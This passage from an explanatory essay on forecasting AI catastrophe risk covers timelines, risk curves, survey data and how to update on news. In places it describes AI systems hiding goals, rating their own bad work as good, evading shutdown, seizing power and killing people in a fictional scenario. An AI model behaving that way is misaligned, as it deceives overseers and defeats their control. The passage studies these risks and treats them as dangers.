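The total also depends on which arrival dates lose probability to "never". Multiplying the three-factor total by 0.9 allows for a 10% chance of no arrival by reducing early and late arrival in proportion, and gives 20.6%. A reader might instead take the whole 10% from late arrival, leaving early arrival at 40% and late arrival at 50%, which gives 0.4 × 31.5% + 0.5 × 17.2% = 21.2%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the chance of no arrival and the steepness of the curve.

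Like the November forecast, the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues leave out deliberate slowdowns. Anyone who uses them and thinks a lasting international ban is possible would need to add the probability of a ban to the line for "never".

The timelines and the risk curve also have to describe the same milestone. Alongside their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Much of their evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI models and had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

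Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about what follows it. People with long timelines often expect the later step to be slow, for instance because AI companies will struggle to collect data on other kinds of work. METR's report contains nothing that should change their minds about that step. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build the broader kind of AI, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

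In the three-factor table, this disagreement changes the total by a few percentage points. Suppose someone gives 80% to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2030, but only 60% to AI capable of causing a catastrophe by then. Entering 80% as the probability of early arrival gives a total of 28.6%. Entering 60%, the correct figure for this table, gives 25.8%. The person could also keep the 80% and re-estimate the risks for the earlier milestone, as long as they change both columns together.

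The last choice is how long after arrival to place the catastrophe. In the fictional *AI 2027* scenario, which Lifland discusses in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, superintelligence arrives in 2027 but waits to kill nearly everyone until 2030, when it is almost certain that it can survive without people.

A delay of this kind makes a large difference when the horizon is near. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2035, and a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. If the catastrophe is immediate, the probability of one by the end of 2035 is 9 × 5% × 20% = 9%. If it happens three years after arrival, only arrivals up to the end of 2032 count, and the probability is 6 × 5% × 20% = 6%. The formula stays the same, but the risk curve must be zero for arrivals in the last three years before the horizon.

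The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. Mowshowitz separates the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference, from the time until AI is visibly in charge and the time until everyone is dead. Humans permanently lose control at the point of no return. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, that could be well before anyone dies, so if the deaths come after three years, the catastrophe might come after one or two.

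Some routes to catastrophe also depend on how quickly people adopt AI once it exists. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before AI in the human range has finished spreading through society. An AI that seizes power on its own may not have to wait for this, but people can't gradually hand their decisions to systems they don't yet use. With a horizon of 2100, a three-year delay hardly affects the total, but a gradual handover that took forty years would, because arrivals after 2060 would no longer count.

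## Estimating how risk changes with the arrival date

The averaging formula needs a risk for every period, and these risks have to come from judgment. It helps to start by estimating the risk if such AI arrived today, because we at least know today's alignment methods and governments. One can then pick a few later dates and ask what would have changed by then, for better and for worse.

Each point on the curve is a conditional probability, so it reflects what a late arrival would reveal about the world as well as the effect of the extra years. In the three-factor table, the risk is 14.3 points lower for late arrival than for early, partly because strong coordination is twice as likely when arrival is late. If the probability of strong coordination stayed at 20%, the risk for late arrival would be 20.1% instead of 17.2%. The better odds of coordination therefore account for 2.9 points of the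 difference, and the lower risks in the individual cases account for the other 11.4.

A delay from any cause should bring those 2.9 points if governments just need more time to coordinate. But if late arrival and strong coordination are correlated only because coordination slows AI down, a delay caused by a chip shortage would not strengthen coordination.

### Why a later arrival might be safer

The most common argument is that alignment research takes time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives a stark version on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, because they think human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. On this view, extra years lower the risk only if the methods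 improve a great deal.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more hopeful about what a short delay could achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that he thinks slower capability gains could give researchers a year or two for alignment, testing and studying how models work internally. He also thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years ago. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by Stephen McAleese, adds that a year close to arrival may also be worth more than an earlier one because researchers can then be more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble the one that will matter.

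Extra time may also help governments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey of AI experts and forecasters in which optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a global one could happen. Such a warning is useful only if it comes well before the dangerous AI and somebody acts on it.

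*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This is weak evidence about how risk changes with the arrival date, because people can want a slowdown for many reasons and the answers don't show how much safer they think each year of delay would make us.

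### Why it might be more dangerous

McAleese also describes a danger of waiting called a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers become cheap and abundant before anyone has built superintelligence. Many more organizations could then afford to build it, and in the worst case a single personal computer would be enough. Some of these organizations might lack the money for a safety team, and some might be too small for inspectors to notice.

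Surplus hardware could also make AI improve faster once development resumes. Gan models a laboratory whose computing power quadruples every year, and assumes that four times the computing power makes capability research twice as fast. If this laboratory paused for a year and then gave capability research its usual half of the computers, it would advance at twice the speed it would have had without the pause. It could instead keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computers and use the rest for safety. The choice depends largely on coordination, because a laboratory in a race has good reason to choose speed.

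A delay may also change who is in the lead. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the November timelines forecast, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), the source of the shallow curve used earlier, Lifland judged that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". He leaned slightly toward thinking that longer timelines would help coordination, because they would probably bring more warnings, but he was unsure because the eventual leaders might not care about alignment at all. That concern is strongest for people who think the present leaders are unusually careful.

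The last argument is that waiting carries other risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 with medicine that a successful superintelligence could develop. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. When he allows for safety progress, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

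This doesn't mean that an early arrival is safer. Bostrom assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls with time, and calculates how long people alive today should wait for it to fall. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves for future work the question of which date would minimize existential risk. The risk curve covers only catastrophes that AI causes, so it excludes deaths from old age or asteroids. A pandemic that wiped out humanity in 2035 would even lower the probability of an AI catastrophe. Other dangers affect the curve mainly by changing how people handle AI. For instance, a war between great powers could ruin the cooperation needed to build AI safely.

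### McAleese's straight line

McAleese's 2022 model uses a very simple risk curve, a straight line. He thought the risk from superintelligence might be 90% or higher if nobody had worked on alignment. Toby Ord estimated a 10% risk for this century, assuming humanity makes a serious effort. Since researchers had done only limited work on alignment by 2022, McAleese chose a figure between the two, 50%, for superintelligence arriving immediately. He guessed that each further year of research would lower this by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

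To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, McAleese compares two kinds of risk. A transition risk, which he calls a step risk, comes all at once with an event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A state risk builds up for as long as the world is vulnerable to something such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Delay gives people time to reduce the transition risk from AI, but state risks accumulate while they wait. Based on Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the total state risk at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the one-percentage-point reduction in risk from a year of alignment research.

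McAleese's break-even rule is to delay for as long as another year lowers AI risk by more than it raises all other existential risks. State risks alone would allow a very long delay. Other new technologies matter more, because they bring transition risks that an aligned superintelligence might help people survive. Ord's figures for these risks, which include engineered pandemics, add up to about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so waiting would still be better under McAleese's rule. McAleese is more cautious than this because nobody knows how these risks will change over the century.

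His rule slightly understates the case for delay when AI risk is high. At an AI risk of 50%, half of the worlds destroyed by some other disaster would have been destroyed by AI anyway. The chance of surviving both is:

P(survival) = (1 − b)ⁿ × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of years of delay, b is the yearly risk from other causes, and r is the AI risk after the delay. If r falls from 50% to 49% in a year, the chance of surviving the AI rises from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. The delay is therefore worthwhile if b is below about 2%, even though r falls by only one percentage point. Bostrom credits a similar rule to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly risk from other causes.

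### Does the risk fall in a straight line?

McAleese called the straight line a guess. He expected progress to slow as easy discoveries ran out, but also to speed up with more researchers and more relevant experiments. He added that even uneven progress has a steady average rate. That is true of any curve, and a fifty-year average can't be used to work out how much safer 2032 would be than 2027. He also assumed diminishing returns, which don't fit a straight line, when he argued that further delay would eventually stop being worthwhile.

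To see how much the shape matters, we can compare his line with two invented curves that also start at 50%.

| Years until arrival | Falls by one point a year | Falls by 2% of its current value a year | Halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 41% | 25% |
| 25 | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 18% | 2% |

The first two curves stay within one percentage point of each other for ten years, so a straight line adds little error for someone who expects the AI within a decade. How fast the risk falls matters much more over that period, as the last column shows. Over fifty years the shape matters too, because the straight line reaches zero while the curve that began at the same rate is still at 18%.

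Slower safety progress can also justify a longer wait. If the only aim is to survive, and McAleese's figures for other risks apply evenly to every year, the best delay is 50 years with the straight line but about 120 with the curve that falls by 2% of its value a year. These inputs are too rough for planning a century ahead.

The risk may also fall unevenly as the arrival date gets later. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, covers the same five arrival periods as Lifland's forecast. The figures displayed with it are 50% for both periods before 2030, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. With a curve like this, a delay from 2028 to 2035 would reduce the risk far more than one from 2050 to 2065.

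Gan gives a reason to expect the curve to flatten. Gan models the danger as a hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Each fixed increase in safety knowledge halves the hazard, which reduces a high probability by less than half. Starting from a 75% probability, halving the hazard throughout the period gives 50%, and further halvings give 29%, 16% and 8%. The first halving removes 25 percentage points and the fourth only about 8.

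The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan applies it to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period would last 18 months. Suppose a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety, then resumes development at the original pace and reaches every milestone up to a year late. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly risk under a set limit, the risk over the whole period falls to 8%.

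A delay of at most a year lowers the risk by 67 percentage points in Gan's scenario, compared with one point a year in McAleese's model. Much of the difference arises because Gan's laboratory already has very capable models to study and devotes enormous resources to safety during the delay, whereas McAleese was estimating the effect of an ordinary year of research in the early 2020s.

The 67 points also depend on an assumption about how well safety research works. Nobody has measured how much a month of this research reduces the hazard, so Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the research achieved nothing, slowing down would raise the risk, because models already in use are dangerous for every month they run, while the danger of moving to stronger models depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long that takes. Anyone drawing a risk curve therefore has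 to decide what people would do with the extra time.

### A race between alignment and catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain of premises includes a probability that alignment fails, but no date by which researchers might solve it. In an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, a modeler with experience in health economics kept most of Carlsmith's structure and added dates, so that a solution to alignment and a catastrophe could come in either order. In this model, if the solution came first, AI could no longer escape human control and cause a catastrophe. An unrelated disaster could also come before either.

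The dates came from the modeler's own 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The median answers put a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, but answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. Using only the medians would always put the solution a few years too late, so the modeler simulated which came first thousands of times, with dates drawn from the survey. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, given that somebody invents advanced AI by 2070, fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

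The world is less than 3.1 points safer, because in some of these runs AI would have caused a catastrophe if another disaster, such as a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, hadn't happened first.

The modeler also fixed the year of invention and found that the risk was about half as high for 2070 as for 2024. Each year of delay added roughly 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though the modeler had little confidence in this figure. McAleese's estimate is one percentage point a year, but the race model started from a much lower risk, so the proportional reductions are similar. Halving over 46 years is a fall of about 1.5% a year, and McAleese's first year of delay cuts his 50% risk by 2% of its value, to 49%.

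The idea behind the race can be turned into a simple formula for the risk curve:

r(t) = r₀ × P(no solution by t)

Here r₀ is the risk if the AI arrives without a solution. Suppose someone puts r₀ at 40%, with a 10% chance of a solution by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Their risk is then 36% for arrival in 2030 and 20% for arrival in 2045. Estimating these inputs may be easier than judging each risk directly, especially for people who already have a view on how long alignment will take. The formula simplifies the original model, in which researchers could also find the solution after the AI arrived but before it caused a catastrophe.

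The main weakness of both versions is that they treat alignment as a single event that brings the risk to zero, which the modeler thought was probably wrong. Researchers may find methods that reduce the danger without removing it, and the race model would then overestimate the risk because it leaves out partial progress. It would underestimate the risk if methods that work on one generation of AI fail on the next, which may also happen. An exploratory version counted a reliable test for misalignment as a success if it came before people exposed AI to high-risk situations, and this lowered the estimated risk considerably further.

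The modeler also cautioned that the model treats time as the limit on alignment research, although money or expertise might matter more, that it leaves out how governments might respond to the danger, and that some of the survey questions were ambiguous. Allowing for either order also turned out to make much less difference if catastrophe is likely to come soon, so someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 can't simply take a third off their estimate.

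### What the expert panel was asked

The survey in which optimists and pessimists agreed about the danger of fast progress was wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. As a rough indication of the panel's size, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 of the experts and superforecasters in wave 8, which ended on May 11, had also answered the first wave in 2025.

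In wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was, under two scenarios, to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle column below shows the experts' figures when neither scenario is assumed, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All figures are medians.

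| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario given | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The slow and rapid columns give the probability of catastrophe by a certain year, not the probability given that dangerous AI arrives. The fivefold gap between them for 2100 therefore doesn't show that early arrival is five times as dangerous as late arrival. In the slow scenario, dangerous AI might not exist until late in the century, or at all. In wave 8, the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If the chance of dangerous AI by 2100 were 70% in the slow scenario (an invented figure), the 2% probability of catastrophe would imply a risk of 2.9% given arrival. The rapid scenario would then be about three and a half times as dangerous. The gap for 2030 is even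 less useful, because the slow scenario would have little dangerous AI by then.

The scenarios differ in more than timing, so someone who learns only that AI will arrive earlier shouldn't raise their estimate by the full difference between the columns. Rapid progress by 2030 suggests that AI is easier to improve than many people thought and that governments haven't slowed it much. AI in that scenario is also good at physical work, which may give it more ways to cause harm.

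Respondents also had few scenarios to choose from. In an earlier wave, the options were slow, moderate and rapid progress, and Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. That leaves no clear estimate for a world in which progress nearly stops.

The panel's percentages also can't go straight into the three-factor table, because they cover a different set of outcomes. They include a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity even if the survivors recovered and stayed in control, but exclude a permanent loss of control that killed no one.

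AI models have forecast the effect of a smaller change in capabilities. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, using the same threshold of 10% of the population. Their median was 0.47%. The models then assumed that the best AI in March 2027 would reach a score on a broad index of capabilities that they had thought it had only a 25% chance of exceeding. This raised their forecasts by a factor of 1.42. A surprise of this size is much closer to ordinary news than a jump from the slow scenario to the rapid one. But because the forecasts stop at 2030, the factor again combines a greater chance of early arrival with any change in the risk given arrival.

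### The slope in the three-factor table

These results give a rough check on the invented risks of 31.5% for early arrival and 17.2% for late. If typical early and late dates are 2029 and 2040, the risk falls by about 5% of its current value with each year that arrival is delayed. That is faster than in McAleese's model or the race model, and far slower than in Gan's scenario, where a laboratory spends the extra time almost entirely on safety.

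If the risk for early arrival stays at 31.5% but we use McAleese's initial rate of 2% a year, the risk for late arrival is 25.2% and the total is 27.7%, compared with 22.9% before. If early arrival were five times as dangerous as late arrival, as a careless reading of the panel's figures suggests, the late risk would be 6.3% and the total 16.4%.

The choice of estimate matters just as much when timeline forecasts change. If a new forecast moves ten percentage points of probability from late arrival to early, the total probability of catastrophe rises by 0.6 points with McAleese's rate, 1.4 with the original table and 2.5 with the panel's ratio.

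## Deciding which factors a piece of news bears on

Before moving, say, ten points of probability from late AI arrival to early, a forecaster has to decide whether the news justifies that change and whether it also justifies changing other estimates. The label on the news is a poor guide, because a single development often bears on several factors. It is more reliable to estimate, for each combination of factor values, how probable the news would be if that combination were true.

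Suppose a leading company announces that outside auditors searched its newest model for hidden goals and found none. This news bears on alignment difficulty, but how strongly depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. If it arrives by the end of 2030, the audited model may be a close predecessor, and a clean audit is less likely if alignment is hard. If it arrives later, the model is probably too weak to show the problem, so it would pass whether or not alignment is hard.

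The probabilities of a clean audit below are invented. In this example, coordination doesn't affect the audit's result, so the eight cases in the three-factor table merge into four, each with the average risk of the two it replaces.

| Arrival | Alignment | Probability before | Probability of a clean audit | Product | Probability after | Risk in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hard | 20% | 30% | 6% | 11.1% | 54% |
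| Early | Easy | 20% | 60% | 12% | 22.2% | 9% |
| Late | Hard | 30% | 60% | 18% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Late | Easy | 30% | 60% | 18% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Total | | 100% | | 54% | 100% | |

Each product is the old probability of the case times the probability of the news in that case. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 54%, gives the new probability of that case. Weighting the risk in each case by its new probability gives a catastrophe probability of 19.5%, down from 22.9%.

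Only the ratios between the audit probabilities matter, so entering 15%, 30%, 30% and 30% would give the same answer. This helps a lot because hardly anyone can say how probable a clean audit was in absolute terms, but many could defend the view that it was half as likely in one case as in the others.

The probability that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 44%, and that of early arrival from 40% to 33%. Treating the audit as news about alignment alone, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 against "hard" whatever the date, would have given a catastrophe probability of 17.4%. The audit also makes the two factors dependent. Alignment now has a one-in-three chance of being hard if arrival is early, and still an even chance if it is late.

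The likelihood ratio should be based on the probability of the announcement, which depends on how it came to be made. If the company had commissioned five independent audits and published only the best, the chance of at least one clean result would be 83% in the early, hard case and 99% in the others. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.84 instead of 0.5, making the announcement very weak evidence.

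### The reasons behind a timelines forecast

News about timelines is often just a number, such as a forecaster's new median. The reasons for the change can matter as much as its size, because they may also bear on alignment.

A good example is *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post on software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Early in 2026 its author raised the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, perhaps 26%. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises 15% to 26%. Lifland and colleagues had updated much further by November, so the forecast is out of date, but the reasoning is still useful.

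The author had seen AI complete very large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. They estimated that, with a good setup, public models could do about half of such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. This was about 20 times the task length that AI could manage on METR's tests, and the author had expected it to be only about four times.

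When a task is easy to check, companies can train a model on it with automatic grading. The model can also write its own tests and keep correcting its work, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. On tasks that are hard to check, the model has to rely on judgment, which the author thought was improving much more slowly.

That looks like bad news for alignment, because much alignment work is hard to check. Tests today cannot show how a model would behave once it could overpower its developers. If AI mostly speeds up work that a computer can grade, capabilities may advance faster than safety research. The author's attempts to automate safety projects give this some support. The models skipped large parts of tasks, made poor choices, and rated bad work as good. The author suspected that some of the apparent stupidity was really misalignment or the result of badly chosen training rewards.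 If so, it would be direct but weak evidence that alignment is hard.

The opposite reading is also possible, because little of the research at AI companies is easy to check either. Most of it requires expensive experiments or good judgment, so the same bottleneck holds back capabilities. And some safety research is well specified. The author's system had already completed parts of fairly simple projects that might take a person between a day and a few weeks, often making up for poor judgment by being more thorough. Redwood Research expected that automating many weeks of well-specified safety work would soon often succeed. This is encouraging for jobs such as building tests and running experiments, but less so for deciding whether a method will still work on a far more capable system, because nobody yet knows how to specify that task well.

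Both readings are mainly about how much alignment work gets done before dangerous AI arrives. The three-factor table includes this in the risks for the four hard cases. Suppose the news is twice as probable if arrival is early as if it is late. The probability of early arrival then rises from 40% to 57%, and the total probability of catastrophe rises from 22.9% to 25.4%. If alignment work also falls behind and the four hard-case risks rise by a fifth, the total is 29.7%. If automated safety research lowers those risks by a fifth instead, the total is 21.0%, which is below the original 22.9%.

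The author had other reasons for the update, including an expected increase in the computing power that companies use for training. If that had been the only reason, the forecast would have carried little information about alignment, and it would be reasonable to stop at 25.4%.

### What an incident reveals and what it causes

A warning incident, or "warning shot", is an event in which AI does serious and visible harm, or clearly tries to, without causing a catastrophe. Such an event can raise the catastrophe probability because it is evidence of danger, but it can also provoke a response that lowers the probability.

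Suppose such an incident is twice as likely when alignment is hard as when it is easy. After one occurs, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 67%, and the total probability of catastrophe rises from 22.9% to 28.5%. The incident is evidence that alignment was probably hard all along, and doesn't make it any harder.

Suppose the incident also frightens governments into action, which adds 20 percentage points to the chance of strong coordination at either date. That chance becomes 40% for early arrival and 60% for late, and the total is 24.6%. The governments' response has undone most of the increase. To bring the total back to 22.9%, it would have to add about 29 points.

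Governments might also respond badly. If they failed to agree on anything after a serious incident, and the chance of strong coordination fell by 20 points, the total probability of catastrophe would be 32.4%. When an incident is first reported, the response is still unknown, so a sensible first estimate averages over the possible responses.

The likelihood ratio of 2 is also disputable. The most dangerous AI systems might be good at avoiding detection, in which case visible incidents would mostly come from clumsy ones. If an incident were equally likely whether alignment was hard or easy, and it raised the chance of strong coordination by 20 percentage points, the total probability of catastrophe would fall to 19.8%.

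If an incident would raise someone's estimate, its absence has to lower it. Suppose an incident in the next two years has a 40% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy, or 30% overall. Leaving aside responses to the incident, the total probability of catastrophe will be 28.5% if there is an incident and 20.5% if there isn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 22.9%, which has to equal the current estimate. People can easily forget to lower their estimates after two years without an incident, because the absence of one isn't reported as news.

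Good news about coordination can also be evidence of greater danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of new AI regulations in the United States. The rules might reduce the risk, but their passage could be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. A forecaster who believes the rules help could therefore still become more worried on hearing that they had passed.

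Someone deciding whether to support the rules needs to consider only what the rules would cause, but someone updating on the news also needs to consider what it reveals. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions could be read either way. Based on participants' explanations, they think most people included what an event would reveal, so we can't tell from the answers which events would themselves make the world safer.

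### Which events would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out in advance which news would matter most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 interviews, 21 with experts on AI and related risks and three with superforecasters. The interviewers asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

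Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. For each event, they estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. Eleven experts answered parts of the shortlist, so each question they saw got only four to six expert answers.

The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be extinction caused by AI and c the event:

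VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

An event scores highly if it would change the estimate a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores close to zero. Since someone who starts near 0% has little left to learn, the researchers divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen, which is −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), where p is the starting estimate. A score of 100% would mean that the event completely settles whether U will happen.

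Actual scores are far lower. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a person who puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance of an event that would raise it to 28%. If the event doesn't happen, the risk falls to 15.7%. A question about this event scores about 2%, similar to some of the best questions in their study. The warning incident in the three-factor table, which has a 30% chance of raising the total to 28.5%, scores 0.7%.

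The table below gives the average scores from McCaslin and colleagues for the five events that the superforecasters found most informative, followed by the experts' top two.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and experts see no useful global response | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
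| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think a pathogen able to cause extinction will be feasible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
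| No AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The first event in the table combines an incident with a failed response, so it is bad news about both alignment and coordination. Its wording excludes cases where the disaster leads people to fix the problem.

The last event shows how differently people can read the same news. It would raise the experts' estimates by a factor of 1.5 on average, but lower the superforecasters' to 0.8 times their previous level. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. Apparently, the superforecasters treated the event as news about timelines, while the experts treated it as news about alignment.

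These rankings are fragile. One superforecaster gave AI systems a 0.5% chance of shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would raise their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer accounts for about 3.1 of the 3.55 points in the group's average score. On average, the other seven superforecasters would not change their estimates. Within each group and period, no difference between two questions' scores was statistically significant.

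There is better evidence that the interviews produced useful questions. Those due to be settled in 2030 scored nine times as high, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Eight superforecasters supplied all the scores for this comparison, so it shows what they expected to find informative. Nobody can yet check whether they will update as they predicted.

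Seven of the superforecasters also considered four of the events in every combination. If all four happened, their average extinction estimate would be 10.7 times as high. Multiplying the average increases for the four separate events gives a factor of about 1,400, which would push their starting estimate of 0.94% far above 100%. The product is so much larger partly because a few extreme answers inflate the separate averages, and partly because the events provide overlapping evidence.

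### Does a warning incident raise or lower the risk?

The experts' estimates of extinction risk would be 1.9 times as high, on average, if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. That would raise the group's average from 17% to about 32%.

Will Aldred questioned this in a comment on the researchers' forum post summarizing the study (Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024). He accepted that a warning incident probably means AI is more dangerous than people thought. But he thought it could also make politicians, AI companies and the public take the danger much more seriously, and he found it far from obvious which effect would be larger. He asked why the experts seemed so confident.

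Avital Morris, who worked on the study, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so nobody should read too much into one figure. The kind of incident might matter too, since people locked out of bank accounts or elections might not respond in a way that reduces extinction risk, or might find it hard to recover. Morris also pointed to an earlier project in which many of the same experts gave the opposite answer about a deadlier kind of incident.

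That project was the "adversarial collaboration" described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that after eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the skeptics.

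One question was about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Participants made one forecast in about ten minutes and, in a separate exercise, spent about an hour on the question.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe | If the incidents happen | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, one-hour forecast | 17% | 23.4% |
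| Concerned, ten-minute forecast | 37% | 23.3% |
| Skeptics, one-hour forecast | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Skeptics, ten-minute forecast | 0.32% | 0.1% |

The one-hour forecasts support Morris's reply, and Morris says the concerned participants gave mostly the same reasons as Aldred. But the same group's ten-minute forecasts point the other way. Perhaps people first think of what such deaths would reveal about AI, and take longer to think through how governments would react. That is only a guess, and with 11 people in the group, one or two could move the median a long way.

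The skeptics have less reason to disagree among themselves about the direction. They expect AI to remain under control and society to react well to early signs of harm. A series of growing disasters would show they were wrong about both.

Neither study settles whether warning incidents generally raise or lower the risk. Both results could be right, because mass deaths are more likely than frozen bank accounts to provoke a strong response. Someone keeping a three-factor table would do better to judge each incident individually, with one entry for what it shows about alignment difficulty and another for how governments are likely to respond.

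The concerned participants also disagreed about a milder warning, a finding by METR or a similar group that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One added ten percentage points to their risk estimate because the finding would mean shorter timelines. Another would be a little less worried because it would show that the tests were good enough to reveal the danger. A third thought it would shorten timelines but also make an adequate policy response more likely, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out."

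A table at least shows what that person's assumptions imply. If the finding is twice as probable with early arrival as with late arrival, and the response adds 20 percentage points to the chance of strong coordination at either date, the total probability of catastrophe falls from 22.9% to 22.1%. The two effects almost cancel, even though the probability of early arrival rises from 40% to 57%.

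## Carrying a change in one factor through to the others

Imagine that a new timelines forecast persuades someone to raise the probability of early arrival from 40% to 70%, and tells them nothing else. To carry this through the three-factor table, they multiply the probabilities of the four early cases by 70/40 = 1.75 and those of the four late cases by 30/60 = 0.5. Early arrival with hard alignment and weak coordination goes from 16% to 28%, for example, and late arrival with the same problems goes from 18% to 9%. The eight risks don't change, and neither do the proportions among the early cases or among the late ones. The average risks of 31.5% for early arrival and 17.2% for late arrival therefore still apply:

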